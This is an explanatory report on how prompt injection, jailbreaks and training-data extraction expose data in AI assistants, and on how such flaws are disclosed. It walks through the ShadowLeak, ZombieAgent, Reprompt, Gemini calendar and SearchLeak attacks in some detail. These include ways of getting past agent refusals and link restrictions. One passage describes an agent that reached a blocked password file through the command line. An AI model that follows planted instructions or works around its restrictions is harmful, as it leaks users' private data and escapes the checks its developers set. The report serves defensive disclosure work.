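# Reporting and disclosing prompt exploits that expose data in deployed AI systems

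## What is being reported, and who takes part

A prompt exploit is text that makes an AI system do something its developer or its user did not permit. Some exploits get a chatbot to explain things its safeguards should block, and others get an AI system to reveal private data. Researchers, hobbyists and criminals keep finding new ones in products already on sale. Whoever finds one knows something that could be used to hurt other people, and the company that can fix the system may not know about it yet. Disclosure means telling that company, and eventually everyone else affected, without revealing the exploit to attackers in the process.

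Take an AI assistant of the kind that offices buy to read mail, search shared files and draft replies. A security researcher sets one up on a test account, fills the account with invented documents, and sends it an email containing one line of white text on a white background. The line tells the assistant to collect the most recent files and send them to an outside address. The researcher then asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The assistant takes in the hidden line along with everything else, treats it as an order, and sends the files off. Nobody had to click on anything, and as far as anyone knows no attacker has tried it yet. (Researchers at Aim Labs found much the same weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025, five months before its publication, according to *EchoLeak* (2025).)

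The researcher in this example is the finder. The company that makes the assistant is the developer, called the vendor in software security. A law firm or hospital that connects the assistant to its staff's mail is a deployer, and it holds the files that would leak. There may well be more than one developer. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out in its taxonomy of attacks on AI that different organisations often train a model, host it and build the product around it.

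A coordinator is a third party that passes reports to the affected companies and arranges the timing of publication. An authority is a public body that should be told, either because the law requires it or because it is prudent, such as a data-protection regulator. One body can be both. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, takes reports directly from finders and works through them with the company concerned.

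The last group is the people whose data is at risk, who are easy to overlook. In its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a coordinator at Carnegie Mellon University, lists the usual stakeholders, ending with deployers and the members of the public who buy and use the product. A client whose letter is in the law firm's inbox may not have bought or used the assistant, and may not know it exists.

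### Three kinds of exploit

The hidden email is an indirect prompt injection, a set of instructions placed in an email, web page or file that an AI system reads and follows against its user's interest. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one run of text. NIST compares this to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The attacker doesn't need an account with the product, only a way to put text where the assistant will read it. The user is often the victim, and anything the assistant can open on the user's behalf can leak. The last stage of the attack is data exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone not entitled to it.

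In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who uses a prompt to get a model to produce output that its safeguards should block, such as instructions for a weapon. The output appears in the user's own session, and any harm happens later and elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, single out universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of blocked requests and which researchers have found even in the most advanced models. An exploit can also work on more than one company's model. NIST calls this transferability and distinguishes it from universality, since a jailbreak can have either property without the other.

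A jailbreak usually doesn't expose other people's data because the session contains none. But a deployer may have loaded a customer database or a confidential PDF into the assistant so that it can answer general questions, and NIST notes that a user can sometimes get the rows or the text back verbatim just by asking. The same is true of the system prompt, the standing instructions that the deployer or developer wrote for the model. Whether a prompt exposes data therefore depends as much on what the system can access as on how the prompt is worded.

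In training-data extraction, the attacker is again the person prompting the model, but the victims are strangers. Models memorise some of the text they learn from, and extraction means getting a model to reproduce it, including personal data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) call a training string *x* extractable if an attacker with no access to the training set can construct a prompt *p* that makes the model output *x*, or Gen(*p*) = *x*. They contrast this with an easier test, in which the experimenter prompts the model with the text that preceded *x* in the training set. Earlier work using the easier test found that many models reproduce roughly 1% of their training data. A finder who has passed only the easier test has shown that the model memorised the data, but not that an attacker without the training set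 could extract it.

An outsider can sometimes get a model to reveal personal data from its training text. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), experimenters sent GPT-J-6B, an older open model, a blank email header 5,000 times. The replies contained, on average over three runs, 374 distinct addresses from the Enron company's emails, which were part of its training data. Models also make up realistic addresses, so the experimenters counted only those they could match against the training text. An outside finder usually cannot do that with a commercial product because the company keeps its training data secret. The finder may therefore be unable to tell leaked data from invented data, but the developer can check.

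A model can also leak memorized data when prompted in a language other than that of the original text. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) translated English web text that preceded an email address, phone number or Twitter handle into Italian, Spanish, French and German. Open models completed some of the translated passages with the real contact details. A developer who tests a repair only in English could miss such leaks.

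### Before harm and after it

Everything described so far is a flaw, the broadest term in use. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a design for a common reporting form, defines a flaw as any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a breach of its safety, security or other policies. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to an honest user has a flaw, even though no attacker is involved. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has done so. An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has occurred.

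Security and safety professionals have not agreed on these terms. Longpre and colleagues define both "vulnerability" and "hazard" as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and explain that security people tend to say "vulnerability" and safety engineers "hazard". CERT/CC defines a vulnerability in almost the same words that Longpre and colleagues use for a flaw, but limits it to breaches of security policy. If a finder fills in one organisation's form using another's vocabulary, the report can easily end up in the wrong queue.

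The distinction between a vulnerability and an incident matters most in practice, and people often confuse the two. When the researcher writes to the maker of the office assistant on Monday, she is reporting a vulnerability. No one is known to have lost anything, and it is sensible to keep quiet while the developer repairs the flaw. On Wednesday the developer's engineers search their logs for similar emails and find that somebody sent one to an employee of a law firm three weeks earlier, and that the assistant sent out forty documents. The developer now has an incident to deal with as well as a vulnerability. Keeping quiet would leave some people exposed, because the firm needs to know which documents were sent and its clients may need to protect themselves. The law may also require a report to an authority by a fixed date.

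The finder normally has no access to those logs, and the deployer's own records may not help either. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, in which the data left from the provider's servers, so the theft might not show up in the user's browser or the employer's monitoring. In such cases only the developer can find out whether a vulnerability has become an incident, and the developer also has the most to lose from the answer. The reliability of a statement that there is "no known exploitation" depends on how far back the logs go and what the engineers looked for.

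Longpre and colleagues begin their form by asking whether the flaw has already caused harm. This is the right first question, though for the reason just given, many finders will not know the answer.

Training-data extraction doesn't fit the distinction well. The researcher with the office assistant could use invented documents. But someone who wants to prove that a model reveals real people's addresses has to make it reveal some, and then they have data they aren't entitled to. It is debatable whether this already counts as an incident, but it is at least a reason to stop early. Government agencies advise companies to require that researchers do no more than is needed to confirm that a vulnerability exists.

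### Coordinated disclosure

Software security has a standard procedure for the Monday case, called coordinated disclosure, in which the flaw is reported privately first and published after a fix or an agreed period. The most recent official account is CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the agency wrote with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. The main steps of the procedure are as follows.

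1. The finder reports privately to the developer, or to a coordinator, with enough detail for someone else to confirm the problem.
2. The developer acknowledges the report. CISA and its partners suggest two to three business days, and a channel separate from customer support, where staff may overlook a report or disclose it by accident.
3. The developer checks the report, judges how serious it is and prepares a fix, ideally letting the finder test it. Engineers should also look for other examples of the same weakness.
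4. Finder and developer publish at a time they have agreed. Until then they are under an embargo, a period in which neither publishes. The public notice often carries a CVE, an identifier for one known vulnerability that lets different organisations be sure they mean the same thing.
5. The developer credits the finder in the notice.

Companies can encourage people to report exploits by offering bug bounties and safe harbour. A bug bounty programme pays finders for accepted reports. Safe harbour is a promise or legal rule that people will not be punished for good-faith research. CISA and its partners offer a sample paragraph that companies can use to state that they consider such research authorised and will not sue over it.

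CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* divides the work differently and adds a final phase, deployment, in which customers install the repair. Deployment is a large part of the reason for publishing problems in ordinary software, since people won't install a patch they haven't heard of. The developer of a hosted AI assistant can often make a server-side fix, which is a repair on its own computers that requires no action from users. CERT/CC observes that public disclosure is less common for problems an operator can fix in place. AI companies have therefore inherited a procedure that ends in publication, but they lack one of the main pressures to publish.

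Coordinated disclosure grew out of a dispute over how to disclose software flaws. Software companies wanted people who found flaws to tell only the company until a patch was ready. Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) gives this as most vendors' definition of "responsible disclosure". Others published full details on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, arguing, as a writer for USENIX (1999) put it, that this armed the security-conscious. Critics replied that it armed attackers. Coordinated disclosure gives the company time to fix the flaw and the public an eventual account of it. CERT/CC prefers "coordinated" to "responsible" because each side had been calling the other irresponsible.

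CERT/CC has held the middle position since 1988. In Communications of the ACM, William Scherlis describes the original aim as a place where institutions could safely share information they might not want in public. CERT/CC takes in reports, arranges fixes among the affected companies, helps to run embargoes and publishes advisories afterwards. It has never promised companies indefinite silence. In a policy it had online in early 2001, it explained that other people were routinely disclosing unfixed vulnerabilities anyway, often with working attack code. ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws*, from the days of Internet Explorer 5.5, gives the example of Georgi Guninski, a Bulgarian finder who went public after giving Microsoft 24 hours' notice.

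### Who, to whom, how fast

CERT/CC sums up its experience in two questions that everyone involved in a case should keep asking: what should I do with this information, and who else should I tell? For AI systems, it helps to split these into three questions.

The researcher reported on Monday. By Wednesday the developer also had something to report, and so did the law firm once it had heard.

It can be hard to know who should receive a report. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* describes a notice that CERT/CC issued about a weakness in every classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. CERT/CC could not say whom to notify, because the inventors of the method could not repair other people's products and there was no list of the companies that used it. Prompt exploits that transfer between models pose a milder form of the problem. Longpre and Appel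 write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers report nothing, or tell one developer and leave out the other firms affected.

Nasr and colleagues discovered their attack on ChatGPT on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August, and waited 90 days before publishing. In early August, before OpenAI was told, several other people found the same underlying trick. One of them posted it on Twitter without realising that the output was training data.

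## How prompt exploits expose data and why fixes are often partial

The office assistant in the opening example leaked files because it read text from a stranger, could open private documents, and had a way to send them out. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", calls this combination the lethal trifecta. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argues that if an AI agent (a model that can use tools such as mail or a web browser) has all three abilities, an attacker can easily steal data from it. He lists 17 cases in commercial products from April 2023 to June 2025.

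The leak stops if any one of the three is missing. An assistant that reads only what its user types never sees the attacker's instructions. If it sees them but has no access to private data, it has none to leak. If it has no exit channel, meaning no way to pass data to an outsider, it may collect the files but can't deliver them.

Untrusted text is the hardest of these to remove. A mail assistant has to read mail, and most mail comes from other people, so the developer has to let the text in and hope that the model won't follow any instructions in it. Programmers largely solved SQL injection by sending the database its command and the user's text separately. Nobody has found an equally reliable separation for a language model, which receives both as one stream and can't reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest of the text.

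Some companies sell filters that try to catch malicious instructions in incoming text. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says these filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because catching them is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. For example, a malicious request to forward an invoice to the accounts department can have the same wording as an honest one.

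Private data is easier to restrict because a deployer can decide which folders an assistant may open, but an assistant that can't see anything private isn't much help in an office. Developers therefore mostly try to block the routes by which data can leave. Willison found that companies had promptly fixed almost all the cases on his list, usually in this way.

Data can leave by many such routes, most commonly through a web address. When a browser or an AI agent opens a page, it sends the full address to the site, and the site's owner can read it in the server's log. If an attacker gets the agent to add a client's name to an address on the attacker's site and open it, the attacker can read the name in that log. Loading an image can leak data in the same way. In May 2026 Willison described a leak in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send messages to the user's own inbox without the user's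 approval. The messages could contain images from outside sites, and data leaked when the user opened a message.

Preventing data from leaving a system doesn't stop the prompt injection itself. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that became available in June 2026, limits outgoing network requests, but OpenAI warns that hidden instructions can still make an answer wrong. Willison welcomed the setting because its limits don't depend on a model's judgement. He also pointed out that its existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker.

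This account doesn't cover training-data extraction, such as the 2023 attack on ChatGPT. The data is inside the model and the attacker reads it in the reply, so there is no separate channel for sending data out that developers could block.

### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

In June 2025, researchers at the security company Radware found a leak in Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that reads sources for up to half an hour and then writes a report. Users could connect it to their Gmail accounts. The attacker sent the victim an email with hidden instructions for Deep Research to find an employee's name and address elsewhere in the inbox, add them to a web address and open it. When the victim asked for a report on the day's mail, Deep Research followed the instructions without showing the victim anything.

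Radware's *ShadowLeak* reports that the researchers needed several attempts to get the agent to send out personal data. The agent recognised a plain request as malicious and refused, and it refused again when they presented the request as the user's own. They made progress by giving the task an official-sounding purpose and having the agent retry after failures. Finally, they had it encode the data before sending, so that later checks received only a harmless-looking string. This version worked every time in repeated tests.

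OpenAI later reprinted much of the email and reported that it worked 50% of the time in testing. Neither company said how many trials it ran, and they may have tested different versions of the model, so the figures don't necessarily conflict.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June through Bugcrowd, a company that handles bug reports for other organizations. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged it on 3 September. Radware published its findings on 18 September.

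OpenAI responded by restricting how ChatGPT opened web addresses. According to the Ars Technica article *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT could now open an address only exactly as it had received it and would not add anything to it, even when instructed to. The agent could still read mail from strangers alongside private mail, but it could no longer insert a name into a link.

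Radware got around this rule within days of publishing. In the new attack, *ZombieAgent*, the email supplied a list of prepared web addresses, each standing for a single letter or digit. ChatGPT opened them in the order that spelled out the stolen data, which didn't break the rule because it never altered an address. The attacker then read the sequence from the server's log.

The researchers defeated another restriction in the same way. OpenAI had tried to keep ChatGPT's memory, where it stores notes about the user between chats, separate from its connections to outside services. A chat that had used a connected service could not then use memory, but a chat could still read memory first and use the service afterwards. An attacker who got a user to share a file with hidden instructions could plant an instruction in memory that made ChatGPT leak data in every later conversation.

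Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025. Bugcrowd asked for more detail the same day, and by 30 September it had reproduced the attack and passed the report to OpenAI. Bugcrowd contacted OpenAI again on 28 October after Radware inquired. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after the report, and Radware published on 8 January 2026, as Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* confirms.

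This time OpenAI stopped the agent from opening links found in emails unless the user had supplied them or they appeared in a well-known public index, according to a summary of *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a separate crawler, with no access to anyone's conversations, records addresses that already exist on the public web. A recorded address is much less likely to contain a particular user's secrets, so the agent may open it automatically. If the address isn't recorded, the agent looks for another source or the user sees a warning. OpenAI rejected a simpler list of trusted sites partly because many respectable sites have links that forward visitors elsewhere.

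This rule is much better than the one it replaced because it doesn't depend on how the agent got the address. But data can still leak if the user clicks through the warning. Willison reports an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid software developers each encountered one clearly dangerous command while working with a coding agent, and only 13.6% refused it. The study tested commands rather than links, but it would be unwise to assume that people reading their email would be much more careful.

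### Reprompt and the Gemini calendar leak

Microsoft's fix for Reprompt, a leak in the consumer version of Copilot, blocked a way for untrusted text to enter the chat. Some AI products let a link open the chat with a prompt already entered. Copilot also ran the prompt immediately. An attacker could send someone a link containing a prompt, and when that person clicked it, Copilot would treat the attacker's text as the user's own.

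Microsoft had given Copilot a safeguard that removed sensitive data from outgoing requests. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) reports that the safeguard checked only the first request, and that the security company's researchers got past it by having Copilot do everything twice. Copilot then followed further instructions from the attacker's server, even after the user had closed the chat. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) lists the user's name, location and details from past chats among the data taken.

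Varonis reported the flaw on 31 August 2025 and Microsoft fixed it in January 2026, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft Fixes 'Reprompt' Flaw That Enabled One-Click Data Theft From Copilot Personal*. The patch blocked prompt injection through web addresses, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot AI attack took just a single click to compromise users*. Microsoft could block this route because a link with a ready-written question is only a convenience, but no one could block incoming mail on those grounds.

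The fix still seems to have missed another form of the same link. In December 2025, Varonis had told Microsoft about an undocumented option that also made a prompt run automatically. The researchers had asked Copilot why a prompt could not run automatically, and its answer described the option. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) dates Microsoft's patch to 18 August 2026, seven months after the Reprompt fix.

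The Hacker News describes how, in the Gemini leak, Miggo Security sent a target a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. The instructions had no effect until the target asked Gemini, Google's assistant, an ordinary question about the week's meetings. Gemini then summarised the target's private meetings, wrote the summary into a new calendar event, and gave the target a harmless answer. In many companies' calendars, the attacker could read the new event.

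The data left through the assistant's ability to create events, which people want a calendar assistant to have. OpenAI's rule about links would have made no difference, because the data never left through a web address. Çıtak (2026) reports in *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* that Google also ran a separate model to detect malicious prompts, but it missed this one because the instructions looked harmless. Another company, SafeBreach, had already attacked Gemini through calendar invitations in August 2025, according to Gülen (2026) in *Google patches critical Gemini flaw that turned invites into attack vectors*.

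SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that Google confirmed and addressed the flaw. *Google Gemini Privacy Controls Bypassed via Malicious Calendar Invites* (2026), a security vendor's article, describes the fix as blocking sensitive commands embedded in untrusted content. If so, strangers' text still reaches the model, but Google has limited what that text can make it do. How well this works depends on how reliably Gemini recognises such commands, and the detection model had already failed at a similar task.

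### How prompt exploits differ from ordinary bugs

Unlike most ordinary bugs, a prompt exploit may work on one attempt and fail on the next, because a model can respond differently to the same text. Radware noticed that OpenAI's restrictions on the agent's tools were also inconsistent in this way. This favours the attacker, who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A defence that stops 99% of attempts will therefore let at least one of a hundred through about 63% of the time. Willison calls 99% a failing grade in security for this reason.

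The attacker can also change the wording indefinitely. Correcting a faulty line of code stops every input that relied on the fault, but teaching a model to refuse one email does not stop every variation of it. Radware stressed that many variations on its published email would also have worked.

Newer models are much more resistant to prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned a test of its coding agent, Claude Code, in July 2026, and none of the 720 injection attempts succeeded against its latest models. But those attempts came from 72 scenarios, and a persistent attacker can try others. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that the researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of his attempts, starting from a request to summarise a web page. In Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*, he found that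 most well-known attacks typically failed on recent Claude models, but he then succeeded with an image that ChatGPT had made for him. Willison would like to believe Anthropic's result but wants more independent confirmation, which seems right.

A fix may block only one path to the data. This also happens in ordinary software, where the attacker has to find another path, but an AI agent may find one without the attacker's help. Google's coding tool Antigravity had a rule against opening certain files, including one that held passwords. In an attack that Willison describes, the model tried two of its file-reading tools and, when the rule blocked both, read the file through the command line.

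The model itself may change between the report and the test. *Claude Pirate* (Embrace The Red, 2025) describes Rehberger's attack on Claude, which sent data out through Anthropic's own file-upload service. After the attack had worked, Claude refused the instructions for some time, although the data could still have left by the same route. An engineer who tried the attack once during that period might have closed the report as invalid. A finder could also wrongly assume that a flaw has been fixed, because when an attack stops working, they can't easily tell a repair from a change in the model. When OpenAI silently fixed ShadowLeak in August, Radware heard nothing for about a month.

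Finally, a technique often works on several companies' products, so a company that reads only the reports about its own product will miss relevant warnings. In July 2026, six months after Radware published ZombieAgent, Willison (2026) reported that Ayush Paul had extracted a user's name, home city and employer from Claude by much the same letter-by-letter method. Anthropic allowed Claude to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, but it had made an exception for links on pages Claude had already opened. Other researchers had also shown that prompts in links worked on ChatGPT and Perplexity before Reprompt used the same way in.

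### Leaks that developers can close completely

Several of the leaks that Radware and Varonis describe depended on ordinary software faults, which programmers know how to repair. But Pascal Geenens of Radware regards guardrails as quick fixes for particular attacks, and Radware calls them largely reactive. Radware and Varonis both sell security products, however, and have something to gain from that view.

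The best example is SearchLeak, which Varonis found in the business version of Copilot and published in June 2026. An attacker's link made Copilot search the victim's mail and put what it found into the address of an image. Microsoft converted such images into harmless text, but only after Copilot had finished writing, and by then the browser had already requested the image. The browser's list of permitted sites included Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which would fetch any image address it received, including one on the attacker's server. Web programmers have known about both kinds of error, the mistimed conversion and the open forwarding, for more than a decade. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) says that the attack needed every step to work, so repairing either error would have stopped it even if the model still followed the attacker's instructions. Microsoft gave the flaw a CVE and patched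 it.

In September 2025, Willison described a similar leak in Salesforce's AI agent. Salesforce allowed the agent's replies to load images only from trusted domains, but one of those domains had expired, and the researchers registered it. If Salesforce had kept its list up to date, the attack would have failed however the prompt was worded.

Reprompt and the Claude leak support this view too. Copilot's safeguard failed because of a programming mistake: it checked one request and skipped the next. Anthropic's rule had an exception that let Claude follow links on pages it had fetched, and Anthropic removed that exception. The rule works however persuasive the attacker's text is, because ordinary code enforces it. ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent are a mixed case. OpenAI's first rule about addresses was too narrow, and a broader one blocked the known attack, but attackers can still inject instructions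 through an email, which is how both attacks began.

Developers can therefore permanently block a particular route for leaking data, even though they can't yet make a model ignore every instruction it shouldn't follow. But this depends on someone being in charge of the whole product, and many users now connect tools from different suppliers through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for plugging tools into AI systems. One tool may read strangers' messages, another may open private files, and a third may post to the web. The combination can leak data even when each tool works as its maker intended, and Willison warns that the companies can do nothing to protect a user who has set up such a combination.

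## Reporting to the developer: which exploits companies accept

Someone who finds a data leak in an AI system needs a way to report it to the developer and rules that cover that kind of leak. Many companies that sell AI products offer neither.

The broadest evidence comes from Piao, Li and Woods (2025), who looked for the reporting rules of 264 AI companies in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They drew the companies from product lists that Gartner, a market-research firm, keeps for corporate buyers. The sample includes makers of large models, AI apps and machine-learning platforms, but not companies that only put a chatbot on their website.

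For each company, the researchers looked for a security.txt file (a standard file in which a website names its security contact), searched the main bug bounty platforms and the web, and checked the company's own site. They found no way to report a vulnerability at 96 of the 264 companies, or 36%. They may have missed a few channels, but someone trying to report a vulnerability would probably have missed them too. About 40% of the companies ran a bug bounty, 16% had a formal policy for accepting reports without paying for them, and another 21 companies gave little more than an email address. Only 8% of model providers had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of data-science platforms.

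Just 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their rules. Piao and colleagues divided what these companies had written about AI into 422 passages. Two of them independently coded a sample of 100 and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.82), and one of them then coded the rest. They counted 140 mentions of particular kinds of AI vulnerability, and noted whether the company accepted or excluded each. The counts most relevant to prompt exploits are these:

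| Kind of finding | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation failures | 8 | 0 |
| Information disclosure | 7 | 2 |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Piao and colleagues turn these counts into percentages, such as 71% for prompt injection and 27% for jailbreaking, which makes the counts look more reliable than they are. If one company changed its rule on prompt injection, the 71% would change by seven points. Model providers also account for 60% of the mentions, so the figures are weak evidence about the hundreds of smaller companies whose rules don't mention AI.

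Companies nearly always accept a finding when the rule describes the damage, such as one customer reading another's data, and are less consistent when it names a technique. An indirect prompt injection that empties a mailbox fits both kinds of rule, so the report is probably more likely to be accepted if it opens with the emptied mailbox than with the injection.

It may also be worth reporting an exploit to a company whose rules don't mention AI. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had no AI rules in its policy, but it had patched a prompt injection that let attackers run their own code through its agent.

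Most of these rules are recent, with 70% of the mentions of AI dating from 2023 and 2024. The earliest dates look unreliable, since the study lists Asana, a maker of office software, as discussing prompt injection in 2020, two years before Willison coined the term. Piao and colleagues revised the paper in January 2026 and presented a poster that June, but the revision and the poster used the same 264 companies. Their record of policy changes ends in August 2025, and Google and OpenAI have opened new AI programmes since then.

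### The rules at the largest developers

The large developers split AI reports among several channels. The main ones with known reward terms are as follows.

| Channel | What it covers | What it excludes | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Ordinary security flaws, including access to data without permission | Model safety issues | $100,000 |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Injection by an outsider that leaks data or causes harm, if it works at least 50% of the time | Jailbreaks | $7,500 |
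| OpenAI GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty (by invitation or application, 2026) | Universal jailbreaks on five biology questions | Other findings | $25,000 |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Leaks of sensitive data, unauthorised changes to accounts, theft of models | Jailbreaks and other content problems | $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers |
| Anthropic model safety bounty (by application) | Jailbreaks of its Constitutional Classifiers | Technical security flaws | Sliding scale; up to $25,000 in 2025 |
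| Anthropic cyber jailbreak programme (2026) | Jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that give help with hacking | Other jailbreaks | None |

The hidden email to the office assistant would belong in OpenAI's Safety programme, which OpenAI (2026) opened in March for risks that don't count as conventional security vulnerabilities. A faulty permission check that let a user open someone else's files would belong in the Security programme, whose top reward OpenAI had raised from $20,000. OpenAI's staff can move a report between the two, so choosing the wrong one matters little. The finder must use her own test accounts as the victims, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*.

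ShadowLeak would only just have met the 50% rule by OpenAI's measurement. The rule saves OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but it's a poor measure of danger. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand users of an assistant, and if it works one time in ten, about a hundred of them will lose data. OpenAI may also reward flaws outside the rule case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy. An exploit that works 10% of the time is therefore still worth reporting.

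It is less clear whether OpenAI accepts reports of training-data extraction. Its list of accepted findings includes the company's own proprietary information but has no entry for strangers' phone numbers that a model has memorised. Someone who extracted them would have to rely on the case-by-case clause, and might struggle to name the clear remedy it requires.

The maximum rewards are also a poor guide to what most finders earn. The Safety programme pays its $7,500 maximum for severe, consistently reproducible problems that come with suggested fixes, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* reported a few days after the launch that the programme had paid for two findings, at an average of $500. The Security programme had averaged about $591 over the previous three months.

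Google moved its AI rewards into one programme in October 2025. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) presented the programme as a single set of rules for people who find flaws. News reports differ on whether those rules cover prompt injection. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* both list it as excluded. But heise online's *Google* reports that Google accepts injections that the victim can't see and that change the victim's account.

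The reports are compatible if Google judges an injection by its result. An injection that only makes Gemini say something silly earns nothing. Leaking sensitive data can earn $15,000 in most products, and altering a victim's account or data can earn $20,000 in flagship products such as Gmail and Search. Miggo's calendar attack seems to qualify on both grounds, since it exposed private meetings and wrote to the victim's calendar. A single Google panel considers each report under both the abuse and security rewards and pays the higher amount. At OpenAI, the maximum reward depends on which programme the report ends up in.

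Google may have paid nearly all of its AI reward money to invited researchers. It had paid over $430,000 for AI reports by October 2025, and its *VRP 2025 Year in Review* lists over $400,000 in rewards from one invitation-only event in Tokyo that April. However, the $430,000 may not include the Tokyo rewards.

Microsoft revised its AI rules more often than any other company in the study by Piao and colleagues, mostly to adjust its rewards and grading. It publishes a separate severity table for AI vulnerabilities. It patched the Copilot leak Reprompt and gave another, SearchLeak, a CVE, which suggests that it treats prompt injection as a security flaw when data gets out.

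Anthropic has several reporting channels, and a finder could easily choose the wrong one. Flaws in its systems go to a bug bounty on HackerOne, a platform that handles reports for many companies. This bounty replaced an older programme, which is now closed. A separate bounty, which researchers must apply to join, covers jailbreaks of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check Claude's input and output for dangerous material. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* also gives an email address for reporting jailbreaks and other safety problems. In 2026 Anthropic added another HackerOne programme, for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with hacking.

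This cyber programme is the most open of Anthropic's jailbreak channels. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement. Finders may tell other affected companies, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic has no equally open programme for jailbreaks about chemical or biological weapons. The essay attributes the cyber programme's openness to outside pressure, after the US government reportedly cut off access to Fable 5 over an alleged cyber jailbreak days after its launch. Anthropic later found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified.

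The bounty programmes at Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks and problems with a model's output, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The programmes focus on ordinary security flaws, such as access to other users' accounts. SpaceXAI asks people to send all "model issues" to a safety email address instead. A prompt injection that steals a user's data is hard to classify under this rule, because the weakness is in the model but the result is data theft. It makes sense to report it to the bounty programme first, as data theft.

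Few of these companies state in their rules how long a finder will wait for an answer. Across the industry, Piao and colleagues found some commitment on response times in 65% of the policies that mentioned AI and 31% of the others, with wording that ranged from "within 90 days" to "as soon as possible". Response times can vary widely even within one company. OpenAI took eleven weeks to acknowledge Radware's report of ShadowLeak, but Bugcrowd replied about ZombieAgent on the day Radware reported it.

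### Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks

Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (2024) gives three reasons for excluding jailbreaks from its bug bounty program. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person using it, which makes its effect on users hard to assess. Google pays only the first person to report a bug, but duplicate jailbreak reports are hard to identify. Finally, a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so it may be impossible to fix them all.

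Google has also argued that such fixes take long-term work by people from several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If so, an endless supply of jailbreaks matters less, because one report can help stop many variations. How much less depends on the number of classes, which nobody seems to know.

Related research by one of the two authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. This suggests that many jailbreaks share a few ingredients, which supports the case for fixing them by class. But it also supports Google's point about duplicates, since it's hard to say whether a hundred combinations of the same tricks should count as separate findings.

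Google's reasons are much weaker for exploits that expose data, because the leaked data belongs to someone other than the attacker, even if the whole attack takes place in the attacker's own session. A company deciding whether to accept a report should therefore consider whose data leaked, regardless of whose session it was.

Duplicates are also easier to recognise when data leaks, because engineers can compare the routes it took. If two differently worded emails both leak data through an image URL, one fix will stop both, and the company can treat them as one bug. OpenAI needed different fixes for ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent, so it had good reason to count them separately. Duplicates are harder to recognise in extraction, because there is no separate route to compare. Two prompts that reveal different people's details might exploit the same weakness or different ones.

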